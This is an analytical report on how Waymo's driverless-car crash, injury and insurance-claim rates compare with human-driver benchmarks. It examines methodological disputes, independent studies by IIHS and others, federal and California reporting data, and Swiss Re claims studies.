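Waymo's any-injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Most of the variation in the percentage differences therefore comes from the benchmark. Waymo compares much better with human drivers in San Francisco than in Phoenix mainly because the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco. Waymo's own rate is slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix.

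The combined reduction of 82 percent also depends heavily on the human crash rate in one dense city, San Francisco. The city accounts for about 30 percent of the miles but almost 60 percent of the any-injury crashes that Waymo is estimated to have avoided. Without it, the overall reduction would still be about 73 percent.

The strength of the evidence for the three 100 percent reductions in serious crashes varies greatly. At the human benchmark rate, Waymo would have had about ten serious crashes in Los Angeles, so having none is strong evidence of a real reduction. In Atlanta it would have had about two, and a fleet no better than human drivers would have none about 15 percent of the time. Atlanta's results for less serious crashes are more informative because, according to Waymo, they reached statistical significance after 5.4 million miles.

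Waymo also divides the crashes by type. The table gives the any-injury figures for all five areas.

| Type of any-injury crash | Predicted | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
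| Secondary (following an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All others listed | 20 | 3 | −85% |

Intersections account for nearly half of the total reduction. In a typical collision between two vehicles, one driver makes the main mistake, so a car that never made mistakes but never avoided anyone else's would still have roughly half of these crashes. The 96 percent reduction at intersections therefore suggests that Waymo's cars also avoid most of the drivers who run red lights or turn across their path.

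Front-to-rear crashes fell much less and now make up almost half of Waymo's any-injury total, compared with a sixth of the benchmark. Each such crash between two cars has one that hits and one that is hit, so about 85 of the 169 predicted would be vehicles hit from behind. Waymo's total of 88 is close to what would be expected if its cars almost never ran into the vehicle ahead but were hit from behind about as often as human-driven cars. This is only an inference, because the data page doesn't separate the two roles. The distinction matters because a car that stops unexpectedly is more likely to be hit from behind. Waymo says its figures include crashes in which someone hits a stopped Waymo.

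The airbag figures fit the same explanation. An airbag deployed in at least one vehicle in about 80 crashes, but Waymo's own airbags deployed in about 13, 95 percent fewer than predicted. In most of the 80, then, airbags deployed only in other vehicles, as one would expect if those vehicles had struck the Waymo with their front ends. The least favorable category for Waymo is head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, where it had 9 against 13 predicted, a difference too small to rule out chance.

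*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) supports part of this pattern with a method that needs no mileage data. It compares the mix of crash types for every company that files reports under the Standing General Order, and found that intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. Because the method compares only shares, it can't show whether the overall crash rate per mile is high or low.

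### From 7.1 million miles to 271 million

Waymo's researchers published the first of these comparisons when the company had driven only 7.14 million rider-only miles, through October 2023. Waymo (2023) first announced an 85 percent reduction in injury crashes, but Kusano and colleagues reported 80 percent in the published paper. Over so few miles, the change from 0.41 to 0.6 injury crashes per million miles amounts to about one additional crash. The paper's confidence interval for the reduction ran from 44 to 96 percent, so it was fairly clear that there was a reduction, but its size was uncertain.

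Kusano and colleagues also compared crashes with any property damage, but the results were inconclusive. Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 16.5 per million miles. That was 57 percent higher than a human benchmark of 10.5 built by scaling up police reports, but much lower than a benchmark of 64.9 from instrumented cars used mostly for ride-hailing. Human drivers have many small bumps that nobody records, and researchers disagree about how many. Waymo's cars detect and report bumps that a person might never mention. About half of Waymo's reported crashes in the study changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

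The second major paper was *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and five colleagues. It covered 56.7 million miles and introduced the division into 11 crash types. As in the current data, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

The overall results have been steady since then. With data through December 2025, Waymo had 92 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer any-injury crashes than the benchmark. In the next update, those figures were 94 and 82 percent, according to Waymo. Los Angeles had the smallest reduction of any city, at 62 percent in that update, and has since improved to 65 percent. The added mileage has narrowed the uncertainty more than it has changed the estimate, at least for any-injury crashes.

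### Disputes over the method

Waymo employees wrote the main benchmark and comparison papers, and the company has an obvious interest in the results. Both papers passed peer review, and outsiders can check much of the work. Waymo provides the report numbers of its crashes, its mileage in each area and the data needed to reproduce the location weighting. Its methods follow recommendations in the *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), which Waymo staff wrote with researchers from other organizations, including the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body that has since made its own comparison.

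The mileage is harder to check, and Waymo's own researchers regard the lack of required mileage reports as a problem for the field. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, states that only one company had published enough data for rigorous analysis by December 2025, and calls for independent oversight. But only a very large error in the mileage would reverse the result. Waymo's 182 injury crashes would match the human rate if it had driven about 48 million miles instead of 271 million, and an exaggeration of that size would show up in California's mileage filings.

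The precision of the comparison depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo's fleet has and how much its crash rate differs from the human rate. Some critics object that Waymo's total mileage is tiny beside the roughly 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive each year, but that ratio has little effect on the precision. Scanlon and colleagues calculated that a fleet with a quarter of the national any-injury rate would need only about 6 million miles to have a good chance of showing a statistically significant difference. For serious injuries, a fleet with a tenth of the human rate would need 56 million miles. Waymo has driven well over both distances. Deaths are so rare that the same fleet would need 340 million miles, which is why Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for them.

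A more serious dispute is over which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. The benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many people would expect a commercial driver to do better than that average. Waymo says the overall average is the right comparison for estimating how its cars change safety on today's roads. It also says the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers can't be calculated directly because nobody knows how many miles they drive. In simulations, Waymo does compare its system with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard.

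Waymo's reply is reasonable if the alternative to its taxis is an average driver, but many passengers would have taken an Uber. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), by Chen and Shladover, compared Waymo with human Uber drivers in San Francisco. The Uber drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles and Waymo had 14.1, or 9 percent fewer. The comparison is weak evidence about injuries because it covered less than a million Waymo miles and included crashes of all severities. The rules about which minor crashes the human drivers reported were also unclear. Still, it suggests that professional drivers would be a useful benchmark if better data existed.

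Comparing Waymo with careful drivers instead of average ones would probably shrink its advantage without removing it. If careful drivers had half the average rate of crashes causing any injury, the benchmark would be about 511 crashes, and Waymo's 182 would be 64 percent fewer. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if careful drivers' rate were less than a fifth of the average.

The data page also makes no adjustment for time of day, although human crash rates rise sharply at night. Using traffic counts from the data company Inrix, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were 2 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. Waymo does about four times as much of its driving overnight as human drivers do, according to its *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). Over 127 million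 miles, Waymo had 82 percent fewer any-injury crashes, 86 percent fewer airbag crashes and 90 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers at the same places and times. Leaving out time of day therefore does not seem to have exaggerated Waymo's advantage.

However, matching the hours makes the question about the average driver more important, because it gives drunk and tired drivers more weight in the benchmark. Waymo estimates that 53 percent of the injury crashes it avoided would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when more people drive in those conditions. The benefit of a Waymo ride at 2 a.m. is probably larger than average if it replaces a trip by a drunk driver, and smaller if it replaces a trip with a sober taxi driver. The study does not identify which trips Waymo replaced.

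The correction for unreported injuries is another uncertain part of the benchmark. The 32 percent estimate comes from national surveys, police data and insurance records, and the true figure may differ in San Francisco or Phoenix. Removing the correction would lower the current benchmark to about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage from 82 percent to about 74 percent. In their early study, Kusano and colleagues found that removing it lowered the reduction from 80 to 71 percent. The airbag comparison needs no correction and gives the same 82 percent reduction, which is further evidence that the injury result does not depend on the correction.

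Waymo does not correct the human rate of serious-injury crashes for unreported crashes, which probably favors the human drivers. Scanlon and colleagues recount that San Francisco health officials compared hospital records with police records and found no police report for 39 percent of vehicle occupants with severe injuries, 28 percent of pedestrians and 33 percent of cyclists. The real human rate of serious crashes may therefore be well above the benchmark. Some of Waymo's serious crashes could also lack a police record, but that is less likely because Waymo has a separate duty to report crashes.

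Comparing crashes counted under different reporting rules can reverse the conclusion. Kusano and colleagues describe a 2024 analysis by the researcher Cummings that found Waymo's crash rate to be four times the human rate. The analysis compared all of Waymo's reported crashes in California, however minor, with human crashes serious enough to appear in national police records. Kusano and colleagues reproduced the factor of four by dividing Waymo's 16.5 crashes of any kind per million miles in San Francisco by the national police-reported rate of 4.1 for human drivers. When they counted only Waymo crashes with a police report and used the local benchmark, Waymo's rate was 71 percent lower than the human rate.

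Waymo's figures also combine every version of its software since driverless service began. More than half of the miles come from the nine months to June 2026, so the figures mostly reflect recent software, but a pooled rate could still hide a bad recent release. Over 5 million miles, Waymo's average rate would produce three or four any-injury crashes. A release that doubled that rate would produce about seven, but a fleet still at the average rate would have seven or more about one time in 18 by chance. Waymo relies on tests before each release to catch such problems, and the public comparison doesn't include those tests.

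Finally, a rate per mile does not measure safety per trip. About 41 percent of Waymo's California miles in the second quarter of 2026 were empty, whereas someone driving their own car is nearly always traveling for a purpose. If the California share applied everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.1 any-injury crashes per million miles with a passenger aboard, including those during the empty miles needed to provide the service. That is roughly 70 percent below the benchmark instead of 82 percent. Human taxis also drive empty, so this adjustment applies mainly when a Waymo ride replaces a private car. (Empty cars also have nobody inside to injure, a separate problem that affects the injury comparison but not the airbag one.)

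### Freeways and newer cities

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five of its roughly 15 metropolitan areas. It leaves out freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides human benchmarks for a future freeway comparison, but Waymo's data page still has no freeway crash rate. The 95 and 82 percent reductions therefore can't be used to argue against California's freeway ban.

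Freeways have few of the intersection crashes that account for much of Waymo's advantage. Human drivers also set a harder standard per mile on freeways. Across 50 large urban areas, their rate of fatal crashes was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways, according to Waymo. A system with the same crash rate on both kinds of road could therefore be much safer than human drivers on surface streets but no better on freeways.

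The ten areas that opened in 2026 also need their own benchmarks. Human drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, so a national average would be badly wrong for both. Atlanta's results suggest that a new area needs several million miles before even its any-injury rate is informative. Until then, the best evidence about Nashville or Tampa is that Waymo's rate stayed within a fairly narrow range in five different places.

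New vehicles and weather make that evidence weaker for some cities. The data end in June 2026, just as Waymo was introducing the Ojai vans that dominate its fleets in Denver, San Diego and Las Vegas. Denver also gets a lot of snow, unlike the five areas in the comparison. In their first study, Kusano and colleagues noted that Waymo's operating domain excluded heavy rain, thick fog and blowing sand, while the human benchmark included crashes in all weather. Such conditions are uncommon in Phoenix and Los Angeles, so they probably had little effect on the results so far, but they will matter more as Waymo expands.

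## Outside researchers' crash studies

The most detailed outside study of Waymo's crashes comes from IIHS, a research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. The researchers built their own benchmark for human drivers and decided which crashes to count, so the study is an independent check on Waymo's analysis. It is a much weaker check on Waymo's data, because the crash reports and mileage came from the company.

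### Deciding which crashes count

Waymo's researchers adjust the human benchmark to account for crashes that people fail to report. Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from Waymo's count. They read the company's written account of each crash in the Standing General Order data and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand.

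The federal files held 1,692 records from all Level 4 companies for July 2021 to December 2024. Duplicates made up 715 of these. The researchers dropped another 239 because they happened off public roads, a human was driving or there was no real crash (a car running over small debris, for example). They also dropped two with incomplete narratives, which left 736 crashes.

A rating stood if two of the three researchers agreed on it, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They always rated a crash as police-reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They rated 80 crashes "yes" and 79 "maybe", and counted both groups. Including the "maybe" crashes makes the automated cars look worse. Waymo had 89 of these 159 crashes, and 64 of its 89 happened with no human driver in the car.

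The result depends heavily on these ratings. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample would give 7.4 per million miles, 83 percent above the human rate of 4.06, while counting only the 25 that the researchers rated a clear "yes" would give 0.5, or 88 percent below it. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 crashes they considered too minor, which seems unlikely.

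Some federal reports mention police involvement, which offers a partial check on the ratings. Police had some role in 16 percent of the crashes rated "no", 42 percent of those rated "maybe" and 68 percent of those rated "yes". Teoh and colleagues take this pattern as a sign of consistent coding and suggest that they may even have overcounted. But most crashes were rated "no", so 16 percent of them is still a large number. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police had a role in about 83 crashes instead of 64, and Waymo's advantage falls to 59 percent. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since police may respond to a robotaxi crash when they would ignore a similar one between two private cars, and they don't always file a report.

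### Results by city and crash type

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference | Difference, injury crashes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −81% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −78% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | no Waymo crashes |
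| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −81% |

The 95 percent interval for the overall result is 60 to 75 percent fewer crashes. The Austin result is close to meaningless, because human drivers would be expected to have only 1.9 crashes over the same 555,000 miles, and Waymo had 2. San Francisco has more data, but a Poisson interval for its 25 crashes still gives a reduction of anywhere from 4 to 58 percent.

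The combined human rate may be skewed because it adds up all human crashes and miles in the four areas, so each city counts according to how much people drive there instead of how much Waymo does. Los Angeles supplies 41 percent of the human miles but only 10 percent of Waymo's, while San Francisco supplies 12 percent of the human miles and 32 percent of Waymo's. Weighting the human city rates by Waymo's mileage lowers the benchmark from 4.06 to 3.84 and Waymo's advantage from 68 to 67 percent. Weighting by year as well as city gives 69 percent, so neither adjustment changes the result much.

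Waymo had 14 known injury crashes, or 0.28 per million miles, about 81 percent below the human drivers' rate of 1.49. Another seven crashes had injuries of unknown severity or none at all. If all seven injured someone, the reduction would be about 72 percent.

Waymo's data page shows a relatively small improvement in front-to-rear crashes but doesn't distinguish between Waymo's cars hitting others and being hit. Teoh and colleagues made that distinction for two-vehicle crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91 percent below that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, 40 percent below the rate for human-driven cars. The uncertainty interval for the second comparison runs from 65 percent fewer to 3 percent more, so Waymo's cars may be rear-ended about as often as human-driven ones. The study doesn't support the idea that Waymo's cars brake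 so oddly that other drivers hit them much more often.

T-bone and angle crashes were 61 percent less frequent than for human drivers. Waymo reports a 96 percent reduction at intersections, but its figure covers only injury crashes and uses different categories. Crashes with cyclists were 19 percent more frequent than for human drivers, based on three crashes where about 2.5 were expected. Companies have to report even very minor contact with cyclists, so this comparison is weak evidence of a problem, and Waymo's much larger dataset suggests that its crashes with cyclists are less frequent than those of human drivers.

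### Why San Francisco looks weaker

Waymo said the IIHS study "confirms our previous peer-reviewed analyses", according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). That is fair for the overall result, but in San Francisco IIHS found a 35 percent reduction, compared with 90 percent on Waymo's data page.

| San Francisco | IIHS | Waymo's data page |
|---|---|---|
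| Crashes counted | Police-reportable, any severity | Any reported injury |
| Waymo driving covered | 16.0 million miles, 2022–2024 | 82.4 million miles, through June 2026 |
| Human drivers | Whole urban area, including Oakland | Counties where Waymo operates |
| Weighted to where Waymo drives | No | Yes |
| Correction for unreported human crashes | None | 32% of injury crashes assumed unreported |
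| Waymo rate per million miles | 1.56 | 0.67 |
| Human rate per million miles | 2.40 | 6.71 |

The gap is mainly due to which kinds of crashes are recorded. California requires police to send injury crashes to the statewide database but not other crashes, and Chen and colleagues note that some agencies send few or none of the others. The human crash rate in San Francisco is therefore probably too low. Injury crashes make up 53 percent of the human crashes that IIHS counted in San Francisco, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix. Drivers in Phoenix must also report crashes at a lower damage threshold, $300 compared with $1,000 in California.

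The missing crashes could have a large effect. If the true injury share in San Francisco were 44 percent, as in the Los Angeles data, the human rate would be about 2.9 and Waymo's advantage 47 percent. With Phoenix's share, the advantage would be 64 percent. Neither figure is a proper estimate, because San Francisco has many pedestrians and may really have a higher share of injury crashes. Counting only injury crashes avoids the problem, and the IIHS data show a 76 percent reduction in those.

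The choice of human drivers for comparison can explain the rest. IIHS used the whole urban area, where people had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, although Waymo drove mostly within San Francisco County during the study. Waymo's original, uncorrected benchmark for the county alone was 3.98. The IIHS rate for Waymo, 0.31, is 92 percent lower than that. The county is the better comparison because Waymo mostly drove there, but IIHS chose urban areas because they were simple to define and it could get their mileage without extra assumptions.

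Waymo's location weighting and underreporting correction then raise the human rate further. Waymo's own rate is also higher on the data page than in the IIHS study, because the page includes injuries that the IIHS researchers thought too minor for a police report. They excluded 31 of the 56 minor-injury crashes across all companies. Both methods correct for the same underreporting, Waymo's by raising the human rate and the IIHS study's by leaving minor crashes out of the driverless rate.

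Differences in timing matter less. Federal estimates of human mileage in the San Francisco area jumped by 28 percent in 2024, which Teoh and colleagues suspect may be an error or a change in reporting. In the study, 84 percent of Waymo's San Francisco driving took place that year. Matching the human rate to Waymo's mileage year by year lowers the reduction from 35 to 27 percent, but the reduction would be 41 percent if human mileage had stayed at its 2023 level.

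### The mix of crash types

*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a November 2026 preprint by Doyeon Jang, compares the mix of crash types without mileage data. Its data on human drivers' crashes come from the Crash Report Sampling System, NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes.

Jang gathered 2,450 crashes from the federal files, 828 of them from 2021 to 2024, the years that the human sample covers. Jang used a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to assign each crash a type based on the company's account, then filtered out minor crashes in two ways. One filter kept crashes with an injury above a set level, a tow or an airbag deployment. The other applied a written version of the reasonable-person test. Jang accepted a difference only if it appeared under both filters.

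Two differences passed. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, was 23 to 46 percent as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was 19 to 56 percent. These shares could be lower just because other types of crash were more common, but that is unlikely for Waymo, because its per-mile results show large reductions in both intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

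The language model classified the crash type correctly in only 74 percent of the cases that Jang could check against other fields in the reports. These errors don't undermine the finding on single-vehicle crashes, because the model identified all 59 known cases and wrongly added some others, so the true share is probably even lower. The turning result is harder to check because no other field identifies those crashes directly. Errors could explain the whole difference only if the model had missed more than half of the turning crashes.

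Jang also found that driverless cars were the striking vehicle in about 12 rear-end crashes for every 100 in which another vehicle struck them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. The IIHS counts, 2 striking and 13 struck, give a similar ratio. Jang took this result from the reports' structured fields because the wording of the companies' narratives seemed to mislead the model. In 26 crashes where those fields listed the automated car as the striking vehicle, the model classified only seven that way. The IIHS researchers used the same kind of narratives to judge which vehicle struck which, so their counts may also be biased in the companies' favor.

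### Empty cars

A Waymo often has nobody inside who could get hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos in police-reportable crashes were empty. Six of those 31 crashes had a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people aboard.

Jang tried to measure how much empty cars affect the comparison of crash severity. Among 167 driverless crashes, 28.1 percent injured someone, compared with 65.6 percent of the human crashes, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Among the 80 crashes in which the driverless car had passengers, the injury share was 43.8 percent and the gap shrank to 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity.

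Jang's 42 percent figure concerns how often a crash injures someone once it has happened. It doesn't reduce Waymo's overall advantage over human drivers by 42 percent, because the lower number of crashes is a separate benefit. The adjustment is also imperfect, because a car with a passenger may travel on different roads, at different times and at different speeds from one driving to its next pick-up.

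By a rough estimate from the IIHS data, Waymo would have had about 29 injury crashes instead of 21 if its empty cars had produced injuries as often as its occupied ones. Both figures include every crash of unknown severity. The adjusted rate is 0.58 injury crashes per million miles, which is 61 percent below the human rate, compared with 72 percent below without the adjustment.

Waymo acknowledges that empty cars explain part of its lower injury rate, but says its figures count injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, whom an empty car can still hurt. A better argument is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and its rate of airbag crashes is lower by as much as its rate of injury crashes. This is good evidence that most of the benefit doesn't come from empty seats. It doesn't establish how much empty seats contribute, because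 many injury crashes, particularly those with pedestrians and cyclists, don't set off an airbag.

Exposing fewer people to danger can also be a benefit. Teoh and colleagues agree but note that robotaxis could cancel it out by adding traffic. Counting only miles driven with passengers, using California's share of such miles in the third quarter of 2026, would shrink the reduction IIHS found from 68 to 39 percent.

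### Human ride-hailing drivers

The data for comparing Waymo with human ride-hailing drivers are poor. The most direct comparison is still a small study by Chen and Shladover, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*. It found that Waymo's crash rate was 9 percent below that of Uber drivers in San Francisco, based on 14 Waymo crashes over 995,000 miles in 2022 and 2023 and 2,158 Uber crashes over 139 million miles in 2020.

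The injury figures are more favorable to Waymo than the overall rate. About 24 percent of the Uber crashes involved an alleged injury, and none of Waymo's 14 did. At the Uber rate, Waymo would have had 3.7 injury crashes over the same distance, and the chance of having none would have been about 2.5 percent. But Waymo's cars did a larger share of their driving at night, when there was less traffic, and some of the cars were probably empty.

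Chen and Shladover also looked at two fleets of leased ride-hailing cars that researchers had monitored in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018. The fleets had 36.2 and 50.5 crashes per million miles, compared with 15.5 for Uber. The monitoring probably caught small bumps that Uber drivers never reported, since ride-hailing drivers are unlikely to have become two or three times safer in a few years. Waymo therefore looks either slightly or much better than a professional driver, depending on which human figure is right.

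Researchers can't easily repeat the study. Uber's 2020 filing to the CPUC was almost complete, but in 2021 both Uber and Lyft withheld so much that only about 30 percent of the required data was available. Waymo says it doesn't use a ride-hailing benchmark because of the lack of public data.

The same study also gives reason not to generalize from Waymo's record to other driverless cars. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors has since shut down, had 58.6 crashes per million driverless miles in its unpaid pilot service and 63.9 in its paid one. Both rates were more than four times Waymo's in the same city.

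### Weaknesses in the federal crash reports

IIHS and Jang both relied on the Standing General Order reports. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that such data can't support safety comparisons without a measure of exposure, such as mileage, and a properly matched comparison group. The first reports may be incomplete or unverified, and some companies learn more about their crashes than others.

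Raw counts can therefore be misleading. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* cites 681 reported collisions involving autonomous vehicles in the city between July 2021 and May 2025. That total covers several companies and includes very minor incidents. In the IIHS sample, which ends a few months earlier, only 82 of 442 San Francisco crashes were serious enough that a reasonable person might have called the police.

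Some fields in the reports are also easy to misread. Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, but Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a search for "None" in the 2021–2024 data returned 455 Waymo crashes and only one from another company. A researcher who used this search to find all driverless-car crashes would get almost only Waymo's.

Tow records have a similar problem, because companies often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In the full dataset, Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. When Jang used any tow as a sign of a serious crash, backing crashes appeared to be ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained.

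Teoh and colleagues also criticized the crash reports. Companies redact parts of nearly all the narratives, and some narratives are missing. Phrases such as "minor damage" are vague, and the injury categories don't match the ones police use. The reports don't distinguish between staff who drive a car remotely and staff who only advise it. The researchers want NHTSA to mark the best record for each crash, standardize the descriptions of damage and require monthly mileage by location.

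In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), institute president David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion. The number of crash narratives to read is already a problem. Three people could read several hundred narratives for the years to 2024, but Jang's dataset has almost twice as many crashes from January 2025 to August 2026 as from the previous four years. Language models can read the narratives, but Jang's results show that their work needs checking.

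NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, so companies no longer have to report many of the smallest incidents. This makes the newer reports easier to compare with police data. A fall in federal reports after that date therefore doesn't show that the cars became safer.

### California's collision counts

The CPUC's quarterly filings are a separate, more recent source on Waymo's crashes. Hubbard reports that Waymo had 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second. The third-quarter rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters of data the CPUC has published in the current format. The table adds rates calculated from the quarterly rides and miles.

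| California | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 291 | 201 | −31% |
| Per million miles | 10.4 | 6.0 | −42% |
| Per million miles with a passenger | 17.5 | 11.6 | −34% |
| Per 100,000 rides | 6.9 | 4.9 | −29% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the fall in Waymo's collision rate from the second quarter to the third. At the second quarter's rate, Waymo would have had about 345 collisions over the third quarter's mileage. Better driving could explain the fall, but Waymo's operations also changed in several ways between the two quarters.

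Empty miles rose sharply, and they may carry less risk because the car isn't stopping in traffic to let people in and out. According to Robotaxi Tracker, 42 percent of collisions in the five worst locations in late 2025 happened during pick-up or drop-off, although those locations had only 26 collisions. If so, more empty driving would lower the collision rate per mile, but it can't explain the fall in the rate per ride, because even collision-free empty miles would leave that rate unchanged.

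Hubbard also mentions the return to freeways and the larger service area as possible explanations. Freeways have fewer collisions per mile, but Waymo used them for part of both quarters, so they probably explain little of the change. Driving in quieter suburbs could matter more, but the CPUC approved the larger area only in mid-August, so suburban driving would have had to lower the rate quickly.

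The season may also have helped lower the collision rate. Robotaxi Tracker's figures work out to 6.2 collisions per 100,000 rides in the third quarter of 2025 and 7.1 in the fourth. The latest rate is about a fifth lower than in the same quarter a year earlier, a smaller drop than the 29 percent since spring. One year of data is too little to establish a seasonal pattern.

The fall also doesn't show that fewer people are getting hurt. The CPUC counts any contact, however minor, and many of Waymo's reported collisions are slight bumps. The California filings have fields for injury severity, but redactions make the figures for the worst injuries unreliable. Comparing collisions in the same neighborhoods before and after the summer would be a better test of whether the driving improved, if Waymo also released its mileage for each neighborhood.

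## Insurance claims

Insurers have to determine whether a Waymo hit another car or was hit by one, because the party responsible for the damage usually pays for it. Crash counts don't make this distinction. Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), has worked with Waymo on two studies comparing liability claims for driverless cars and human drivers. In the larger study, Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury than the general population of drivers.

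### What a liability claim measures

Third-party liability insurance pays for harm that a driver does to other people. Property-damage coverage pays for damage to their vehicles and other belongings, and bodily-injury coverage pays for medical and related costs. After a crash, a claims adjuster assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility. The first of the two studies, *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023), counted claims that had led to a liability payment or probably would, and treated each one as a sign that the policyholder was at least partly responsible.

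When another driver rear-ends a stopped Waymo, the crash counts in Waymo's record, but the other driver's insurer normally pays. Other drivers rear-end Waymos far more often than Waymos rear-end them, so Waymo's advantage over human drivers should be larger in claims than in crashes. The published figures fit this, with 92 percent fewer injury claims and 82 percent fewer injury crashes, although they cover different periods and use different benchmarks.

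*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) puts Waymo's rates at about 5.4 federally reported crashes and 0.43 liability claims per million miles. Waymo (2024) cites the low claim rate as robust evidence that it was not responsible for the vast majority of its collisions, but claims alone can't establish this because many reported collisions are too minor for anyone to claim. Injuries are a better test, and Waymo has about eight injury crashes for every injury claim, while the human benchmarks imply about four. This rough comparison suggests that Waymo is responsible for a smaller share of its injury crashes than human drivers are of theirs.

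Claims also avoid some of the problems caused by different reporting rules, because someone with a damaged car has much the same reason to claim against a robotaxi as against a private driver. However, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), IIHS says about half of human drivers' crashes go unreported, partly because people fear higher premiums. Two private drivers may settle a dented door in cash, which is hardly possible with an empty taxi. Such unreported crashes would make the human claim rate too low. On the other hand, Waymo's camera footage may help it defeat claims that a human driver would have to pay.

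Empty cars distort comparisons of insurance claims less than comparisons of injury counts. A Waymo has no driver who could be injured, but the claims figures for human drivers also mostly exclude the driver's injuries, because a driver who causes a crash can't claim for them under their own liability coverage. Injured passengers can claim, however, so empty miles still lower Waymo's claims rate somewhat.

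Payments are an imperfect sign of responsibility. An insurer may pay a small, doubtful claim because contesting it would cost more. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance and an author of both studies, told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric" because payouts can have other causes. Claims can also arrive months after a crash, and disputes can keep them open for much longer.

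### The two Swiss Re studies

The first study covered 3.87 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix up to August 1, 2023. The second covered 25.3 million miles up to July 2024 and added Los Angeles and Austin. The expected claims in the table come from the published rates and percentages. The intervals use the same Poisson method as Waymo's crash comparison, with the human figures taken as exact.

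| Study and human benchmark | Type of claim | Expected | Waymo | Difference | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, all drivers | Property damage | 13 | 3 | −76% | 30% to 95% |
| First, all drivers | Bodily injury | 4 | 0 | −100% | 14% to 100% |
| Second, all drivers | Property damage | 75 | 9 | −88% | 77% to 95% |
| Second, all drivers | Bodily injury | 25 | 2 | −92% | 71% to 99% |
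| Second, recent cars | Property damage | 64 | 9 | −86% | 73% to 94% |
| Second, recent cars | Bodily injury | 20 | 2 | −90% | 64% to 99% |

One collision can lead to both types of claim, so the rows may overlap.

Di Lillo and colleagues based the first study's human benchmark on more than 600,000 claims from 2016 to 2021. Insurers know where a car is registered but often not where it crashed, so the researchers selected cars registered in the zip codes where Waymo operated. They then converted years of insurance into miles. For example, if 4 of every 100 insured cars cause a property-damage claim in a year, and each car travels 12,000 miles, the rate is 4 claims in 1.2 million miles, or 3.3 per million. Finally, they weighted the rates for San Francisco and Phoenix by Waymo's mileage in each city.

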